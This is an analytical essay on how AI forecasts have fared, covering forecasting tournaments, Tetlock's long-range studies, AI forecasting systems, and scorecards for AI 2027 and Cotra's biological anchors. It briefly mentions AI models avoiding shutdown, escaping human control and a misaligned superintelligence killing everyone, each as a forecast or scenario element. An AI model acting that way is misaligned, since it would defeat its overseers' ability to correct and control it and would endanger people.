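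Superforecasters on the LEAP panel later made a similar mistake. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median for the leading companies, however, was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

Forecasts about the rest of society have been more accurate, or wrong in the other direction. Most LEAP panellists expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute says forecasters also did not underestimate AI in studies of how much it helps its users. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name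 computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve and how much its makers would earn. They have been much less prone to underestimate how quickly other people and institutions would change. This pattern is tentative because only a handful of questions covered adoption. It matters for AI risk because most accounts of a catastrophe depend on how people use and control AI as well as on how capable it is.

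### How little has been scored on harm

In the 2025 survey, the questions most closely related to harm were about OpenAI's own risk ratings. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities and rates each area of risk from low to critical. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, which includes a model's ability to avoid shutdown. OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did.

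Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training make such weapons. It compares this with the biologists and superforecasters who misjudged when AI would beat virologists on a laboratory test. In both cases the forecasters were wrong about what a model could do in an assessment. Nobody has scored them on how often people use models for an attack.

Tournament questions that rely on companies to classify their own risks can also become unanswerable when a company changes its categories. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and stopped tracking persuasion, so the survey's question on that subject was never resolved. AI Digest at first expected the question about weapons to fail for the same reason, but Epoch AI's final review counted it as a yes.

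Forecasts of catastrophes can hardly be tested. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and the AI experts put it at 0.35%. If no such disaster happens by then, that outcome will have been about 1.003 times as likely (0.9999 ÷ 0.9965) under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', which is almost no evidence for choosing between them. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that AI would permanently escape human control by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% would score only slightly worse.

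Forecasters can try to avoid this problem by asking broader questions that a panel later judges, but respondents can easily misunderstand them. One LEAP question about the overall pace of AI progress asked participants to predict what the panel would say, and the first version of the report presented their answers as probabilities of the progress itself. The blogger titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. titotal recommended asking directly how likely each level of progress is, and adding separate questions that organisers can score.

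### From missed benchmarks to a higher estimate of risk

The XPT allows a rough check on how far superforecasters' estimate of extinction should move if its only error is timing. Without that check, someone who learns that they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance might simply raise the estimate in proportion.

In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their median for extinction by 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, on the assumption that advanced AI had arrived by 2070. The two figures should fit together as follows:

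Risk of extinction = (chance of advanced AI by 2070 × risk if it arrives) + (chance that it does not × risk if it does not)

If the overall risk of extinction is 0.225% and the risk if advanced AI arrives is 1%, the chance of its arriving by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. This is only a rough calculation, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other in the way one person's beliefs would be. If the same forecasters now thought advanced AI was 60% likely by 2070, their estimate of extinction would rise to at least 0.6%. If they became certain of it, the estimate would rise to 1%, still half of the 2% that the AI experts in the same survey gave without any assumption about when advanced AI would arrive.

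Even the fourfold increase may be an overestimate. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later one was about human extinction and did not specify a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%, so some of them may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their second answer.

There is also a reason to think the 1% is too small. If advanced AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2065, people will have lived with it for 70 years by 2100 instead of 35. The superforecasters' answers suggest that this matters, because their median rose from 1% to 3% when the question asked about extinction by 2200 instead of 2100. An early arrival would also leave less time to learn how to control such systems and to write laws for them. Forecasters who now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2022 should therefore probably raise the 1%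 as well, though they can't work out from the benchmark results how much to raise it.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report expected AI to become powerful but still gave a low estimate of the risk, mainly because they were confident that people would stop a disaster before it became irreversible. A perfect score on MATH is very little evidence against that prediction.

Benchmark results may not even settle disputes about timing. A surprising result favours one view of AI over another only if it was more likely under that view. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the research benchmarks than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Some of the people with later dates may have expected scores to rise just as quickly but thought that the tests measured less. Epoch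 AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He disagrees with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, largely about what benchmarks mean.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. By August, several milestones in Cotra's forecasts had come early, but Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence against automatically raising the odds of the more extreme events. Cotra had picked the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI too.

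The misses weaken one common argument for low risk, that AI will progress slowly. The skeptics in the Institute's adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and some superforecasters in the XPT wrote that recent progress in AI was just another round of hype. Anyone whose estimate of extinction risk relied on slow progress should now raise it, perhaps by a lot. Someone who expected rapid progress but trusted governments and companies to respond in time has much less reason to change their estimate, since the few scored questions about the rest of society have mostly resolved as forecasters expected.

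The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will again have been badly wrong about timing, but people could still disagree about whether the systems are under control.

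## Whether skill on short-term questions extends to distant and rare events

The organisers of the XPT hoped that its short-run questions would help show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found that those who were most accurate about 2024 had not given unusually low or high estimates of extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

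This is good evidence against a strong link but not against a moderate one. With 169 participants, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also shrinks the observed correlation, which is roughly the true correlation between skill and belief multiplied by √r, where r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill. If r were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which the Institute could have missed. Nobody knows r for the XPT, but with only 38 questions it is probably low.

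The mix of subjects may also have hidden a link. The experts expected rapid change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology, so a single score combines a strength and a weakness that may come from the same outlook. Scoring the AI questions alone would avoid this, but their four results amount to little more than one surprise, which is too little evidence to rank 169 people.

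The Institute has also acknowledged that superforecasters and experts agreed on many of the short-run questions, so the answers to those questions could not support one group's view of 2100 over the other's. When the next questions resolve in 2030, the Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction.

### Why the most worried were extreme only at long range

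Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them soon. That would also help explain why four months of discussion changed so few minds.

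The same pattern could appear if the worried participants were reasoning well. Most arguments for extinction risk concern AI systems far more capable than those of 2022, so someone who accepts these arguments should expect little trouble in the first few years and much more later. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find cases where the participants' theory implied an early warning sign and check whether the participants predicted it.

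The overestimate of other people's forecasts is clearer evidence of a mistake, because the researchers could check it. But people often assume that others agree with them, and they can misjudge colleagues' opinions while being right about AI. A lack of feedback could also distort low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock has tested long-range skill more directly. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list, along with 40 questions about whether countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders redrawn. After the last forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion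 Variables in World Politics*.

The forecasters worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero. The experts (15 on nuclear weapons across the two years and nine on borders) had postgraduate training and considered the topic central to their work. The rest were well-educated generalists who had not been selected for accuracy, so this was not a test of superforecasters.

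The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last two columns show the scores of two simple rules. One assigns every case a probability equal to the frequency at which changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other always predicts no change.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
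| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts still had an advantage after 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts had given 52% and 13%. On border questions, expertise made no difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and his co-authors think the most likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of secession.

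They had also expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger that their careers depended on. But when the specialists put a country's chances above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. This is some evidence against assuming that people overstate the dangers they study, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI specialists do.

Only three countries changed status, however. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. A small group of experts who were right about those three would look skilled on the whole list. As a check, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as though Iran had also acquired the bomb, and the experts' advantage grew slightly.

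They also projected the trend in errors further ahead. When predicting borders a little over fifty years ahead, forecasters would do no better than someone who answers 50% to every question, while the nuclear experts would still do better than that at a hundred years. This is a weak test for rare events, because someone who always predicts no change will also pass it if fewer than a quarter of the cases change.

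### Why these results may not carry over to AI

Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving variables with known warning signs to give forecasters a fair chance. They admit that the results are partly due to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". An attentive newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil as future nuclear powers. AI forecasters have no such list of candidates, and AI has changed much faster than national borders do.

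The steadiness of the risk matters too. If an event has the same probability f every year, its chance of happening within T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

The forecasters' answers for 10 and 25 years roughly followed this formula, and the nuclear experts' answers followed it most closely. But people do not expect the risk from AI to be steady. The XPT's superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030. At a constant annual rate, that would come to about 0.001% by 2100, but they gave 0.38%, nearly 400 times as much. They therefore expected almost all the risk to come from changes after 2030, and skill at projecting a steady risk is weak evidence of skill at judging when a risk will stop being steady.

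In one of the 1997 questions, Tetlock asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This resembles AI extinction more closely, because there had been no cases since 1945 from which to estimate a base rate.

| Within | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because there was no such attack. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 75, so the better record does not help anyone choose a forecast for 2097. The ranking would also have reversed if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, giving the experts the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Even if the true risk had been as high as 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of 25 years without a war, so the experts may have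 been complacent and lucky rather than better at understanding the danger.

People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of war, and the correlation was stronger for hundred-year forecasts (0.77) than for ten-year ones (0.55). The sample was only 34 people, but the result fits the idea that forecasters rely more on a general theory of the world when they have less specific evidence. If that happened in the XPT, the dispute about 2100 is largely between theories of AI, and scores on short-run questions will help settle it only where those theories imply different forecasts for the near future.

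### What older forecasts can teach

Luke Muehlhauser searched for a larger record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that we can learn very little from them.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a computer that could beat people at chess but do nothing else would count. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. One from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, so researchers had to guess.

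Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Most of the old exercises had no simple rule for comparison, so a forecaster could look impressive by predicting things that were nearly certain. Few organisers had planned to check the answers, so participants had little reason to be careful. When one method did better than another, nobody could tell why, because the researchers had not assigned forecasters to methods at random.

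Muehlhauser commissioned a new study that aimed to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it had many of the same problems. Tetlock's research avoided most of them, but most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were about events only one to six months ahead.

The XPT used precise questions, numerical probabilities and simple rules for comparison, which fixed the faults within the organisers' control. That left Muehlhauser's worry about whether evidence from one kind of forecasting applies to another. He was writing about predicting the results of charitable grants, which often have no obvious base rate, but the worry applies more strongly to forecasts of human extinction.

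### How large the superforecasters' advantage is

The case for trusting superforecasters on AI also depends on how much better they are than specialists on ordinary questions. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run a research consultancy, reviewed the evidence in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) and became less confident in the superforecasters' advantage as they read.

The famous claim that the best amateurs beat American intelligence analysts by 30% came from an unsourced leak to the Washington Post. Leech and Yagudin traced it to an unpublished study that found a gap of 35% but combined the two groups' forecasts differently. The study gave more weight to amateurs with better past records and applied several other improvements to their forecasts. The analysts had traded in a prediction market, which gave more weight to those who were more confident at the time. When the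 comparison used similar methods, the amateurs' lead fell to 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

The method used to combine forecasts can improve the score even when no forecaster becomes more accurate. Suppose several forecasters each give a 70% chance to every event in a set. Because each knows something the others don't, their combined information supports a higher probability, and 85% of the events happen. A simple average stays at 70%, for an expected Brier score of 0.15. If the organiser raises the average to 85%, the score improves by 15%, to about 0.13.

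Other comparisons also show modest differences. The forecasting company Hypermind compared experts with experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious disease. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. All the experts had volunteered to forecast, so the gap might be larger for experts in general. In other cases, people with inside information were ahead. American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but on 18 February 2022 forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

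Leech and Yagudin suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability, but they found too little data to say whether top forecasters beat top experts. Yagudin helps lead the forecasting group Samotsvety and would benefit from a larger estimate of forecasters' advantage, which makes this conclusion more believable.

The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did better than random guessing, but they had trouble beating simple extrapolation or well-informed people from other fields. The book has a reputation for showing that experts do no better than chance, a reading that Tetlock and colleagues reject.

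Forecasters' advantage of about 10% on political questions gives a government little reason to prefer their 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to the experts' 3%. Leech and Yagudin make a better argument for forecasters, which is that their public scores let a government find the best one, while it may have no way to tell the best expert from an average one. To apply this argument to AI, a government would need scores on questions that test understanding of AI risk, and the XPT has not yet produced them.

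### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so they might eventually supply the missing evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which asks for probabilities of future events so no system can have memorised the answers. The Institute generates half of the questions, called "dataset" questions, from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. It takes the other half, called "market" questions, from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. When the Institute introduced the test in *ForecastBench* (2024), the best language models were less accurate than superforecasters.

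By July 2026 AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events. The system searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines several models' forecasts.

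Good Judgment disputes the comparison, partly because the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters in that test also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment has its forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledged that the original superforecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The scores therefore rely on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Superforecasters quoted by Good Judgment add that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually succeed by luck.

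Copying is also a problem. ForecastBench shows systems the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared every entrant with the price it had been shown. By 11 August, none of the 527 entrants had beaten that price by more than luck could explain, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. If neither can beat the price shown with the question, the market questions are a weak test of which has better judgment.

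Contests on Metaculus avoid relying on old human scores, because professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question on Metaculus's scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Good Judgment had cited these contests in July as evidence that professionals were well ahead, but the 2026 results no longer support that.

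The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but their record has the same gap on long-term questions as the human one. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that these mostly have the shortest horizons.

Some evidence suggests that the skill weakens on other kinds of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. AI systems also tend to underestimate AI, as humans do. In the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI has since solved one.

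### Whether AI forecasters make rare events testable

Measuring skill at small probabilities takes hundreds or thousands of questions, which is more than most people will answer carefully, but AI systems can answer that many. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and answered 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these forecasts were right, but at $8 a question an organiser can ask many questions that resolve sooner.

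Suppose a system gives the same small probability p to many independent events. If p is correct, about 3/p questions are enough for a 95% chance that at least one of the events happens. If none does, p was probably too high. The table applies this to four probabilities, three of them superforecasters' medians from the XPT.

| Probability | Where it comes from | Questions needed | Cost at $8 each |
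|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | For comparison | 300 | $2,400 |
| 0.38% | AI extinction by 2100 | 790 | $6,300 |
| 0.01% | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 30,000 | $240,000 |
| 0.0001% | AI extinction by 2030 | 3 million | $24 million |

The question counts in the first two rows are easily achievable. Writing thirty thousand independent questions would be much harder, and three million is hardly realistic. Still, organisers could soon learn whether events to which an AI system gives a one-in-300 chance, such as plane crashes, coups and bank failures, happen about that often, which nobody has been able to establish for human superforecasters.

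Tetlock and colleagues recommend simulations as a further test because history runs only once, so nobody can learn whether a war that did not happen had been likely. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Alexander explains that researchers can replay a game from the same point as often as they like and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one decision and measure its effect, which would test forecasts about policies, which are hard to score in tournaments. If an outcome occurs in one game out of a thousand, researchers know its probability and can check a forecaster's estimate against it.

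Neither method can test forecasts of unprecedented events, because calibration is an average over many questions. Suppose a system gives a 0.1% chance to each of 10,000 events, one of which is extinction from AI. If the system is well calibrated, about ten of the events will happen. If the true chance of extinction is 10%, a hundred times the system's estimate, the expected number rises only from 10 to 10.1. No test of the system's overall record could detect this error, even though extinction is the only event on the list that might matter to everybody.

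Forecasting an unprecedented event also requires different knowledge from forecasting a rare one such as a plane crash. Crashes have many separate causes, and their frequency changes slowly. Extinction from AI depends heavily on a few facts, such as whether developers can control systems more capable than themselves. A forecaster who is wrong about those facts will be wrong about every question that depends on them, however well they have learned the frequency of crashes. *Freeciv* also has fixed rules, while part of the dispute about AI is whether it will change how the world works.

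More capable systems might still forecast unprecedented events well by understanding them. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could know nearly everything that determines whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, that question involves less chance than a football match. But it too won't be resolved for decades, so people would have to judge the system's understanding by its arguments, as Larsen thinks they should judge a specialist's.

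In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. People who share his concerns about AI had recently put a lot of money and effort into securing such a treaty. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the systems' strengths, and pointed out that AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting AI. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

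## How scenarios and big-picture arguments about AI have fared as predictions

Some of the scenarios and broad arguments that people prefer to tournament forecasts are now old enough to check. They rarely include a probability for each claim, so anyone scoring them first had to decide what counted as a prediction.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI starting in 2022. Each year was his best guess at what would follow from the one before. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what developers would obviously do next. Once a model could predict text, they would train it to chat, then to write notes to itself while working towards an answer, and then to work with other models in what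 he called "bureaucracies". The last two resemble today's reasoning models and AI agents. He also expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

Some of his predictions failed. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and political groups to retreat into separate internets full of AI propaganda. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, but they mostly trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

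*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims about the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the claims overall, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. His technical claims did better than those about society, and he tended to underestimate AI's capabilities. The scores are rough, because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after consulting Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The scorer marked as wrong a claim that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought the claim was exactly right.

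In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario that "He got it all right," then listed exceptions. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Still, few people in 2021 described the next few years of AI this well, and Kokotajlo had no trend in chatbots to extrapolate.

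### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for a more extreme story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story ends either with a negotiated slowdown or with a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues described 2027 as the most likely single year and said their median dates were somewhat later.

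Lifland and Kokotajlo both put their names to *AI 2027*, but they did not find its timeline equally likely. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to the scenario, Lifland put it at about the 80th percentile of speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. If progress turns out somewhat slower than in the scenario, Lifland's forecast will look better than Kokotajlo's.

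*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measures the pace of events as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall estimate was 65%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. The table gives some of the AI Futures Project’s comparisons.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
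| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, by the authors' estimate |

The scenario's revenue forecast was much more accurate than that of respondents to the annual AI forecasting survey, who expected $16 billion for three companies combined. The scenario came out a few months later, when more information was available, but that can't explain most of the difference. Both forecasts of SWE-bench scores were too high.

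The overall pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged by category, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than the other measures, and this gave them a worse grade.

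Kokotajlo and Lifland also did badly on the measure most important to their story, how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts reported that it was rising at only 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and that from this lower starting point it had grown at about the rate they expected. This is a fair defence of the trend they predicted, but it also means they misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote.

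Their expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or the early 2030s (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

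AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. FutureSearch, which makes its own forecasts of AI timelines, noted that AI Futures Project's forecasts had been moving towards its own date of 2032 until the April update moved them back the other way by about a year and a half. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project had promised revisions in both directions.

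The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the 2025 scenario predicted the speed-up better than the formal model its authors built afterwards.

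METR's figure is an estimate, though, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Within nine months, the speed-up of AI research went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it, which suggests that it is hard to measure as well as fast-moving. Tadepalli (2026) also argues, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, that evidence of AI automating AI research does not show that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in fields where data are harder to collect. METR's report therefore gives people who expected progress to stall at that point no reason to change their minds.

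### Two outside scorecards

About a year after the AI 2027 scenario was published, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) checked 53 of the scenario's claims. It classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. One could fairly report this as 26% confirmed, 51% on schedule or better, or 87% on schedule or better among the 31 claims with a clear status.

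The tracker's author found that AI's capabilities had mostly arrived later than the scenario predicted, while the dangers and political effects had arrived earlier. For example, Anthropic had reported that a model found thousands of unknown security flaws, about a year before the scenario's AI was due to be that capable. A later assessment by MIT Technology Review found nearly the opposite. It judged the scenario broadly right about coding, hacking, revenue and spending on data centres, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

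The tracker and MIT Technology Review differ partly because AI improved a lot between their assessments. They also sorted the claims differently. The tracker counted hacking as a security risk, while the magazine counted it as a capability, so the same success supported opposite conclusions.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy modelled when transformative AI might arrive. It estimated the computation needed to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the human brain, and then projected when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the method and expected transformative AI much sooner.

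In a passage that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander wrote that Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. Her big error was about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her report estimated it at about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task, while Alexander puts the true rate at 200%.

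Over five years, progress of 30% a year makes computation 3.7 times as effective, and progress of 200% makes it 243 times as effective. A simple model shows what this does to the date. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending and cheaper hardware together double the available computation every year, and that transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best systems of 2020:

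At 30% a year: ln(10¹²) ÷ ln(2 × 1.3) = 29 years, or 2049

At 200% a year: ln(10¹²) ÷ ln(2 × 3) = 15 years, or 2035

One wrong number alone moves Cotra's forecast by 14 years, so someone who had checked the premises one by one in 2020 and found most of them sound could still have been badly misled about the date.

By 2022, Cotra had moved the median forecast for transformative AI from a later date to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls the original conclusion "twenty years too late". Transformative AI has not arrived, so he is comparing Cotra's forecast with current expectations, which his essay says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If nothing transformative happens by 2031, Cotra's 90% chance of a later date will have been right. So far, Cotra has a track record on spending, hardware and algorithms, but not on the report's main question of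 when transformative AI will arrive.

### The sceptical view

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, makes few predictions with dates. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and by late 2026 it had not had large effects on growth or employment. This fits their view but does little to confirm it, because almost everyone expected the same. Even in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, AI made no difference to economic growth in 2026.

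AI use has spread faster than a comparison with electricity might suggest. Kokotajlo had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he told Collier that the number was already in the billions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one, which they say is the slow part. That is plausible, but they gave no figure for how much adoption by 2026 would have counted against their view.

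They made a more specific prediction about one limit on AI's abilities, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. This has held so far, although the best bots on Metaculus have almost caught up with the team of professionals.

The blog Second Thoughts tested the sceptics' view that AI is a normal technology by three predictions: AI's skill on benchmarks would carry over poorly to ordinary work, people would be slow to adopt it, and it would not become radically superhuman because real problems need trial and error. A reader objected that this let the sceptics claim victory too easily, since all three predictions could come true without AI being a normal technology. The evidence from 2026 on the first prediction is mixed. AI has proved theorems that defeated mathematicians but, as Cotra found, was still far from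 being able to organise a large event. The proofs don't refute the third prediction, because mathematics needs no trial and error in the physical world.

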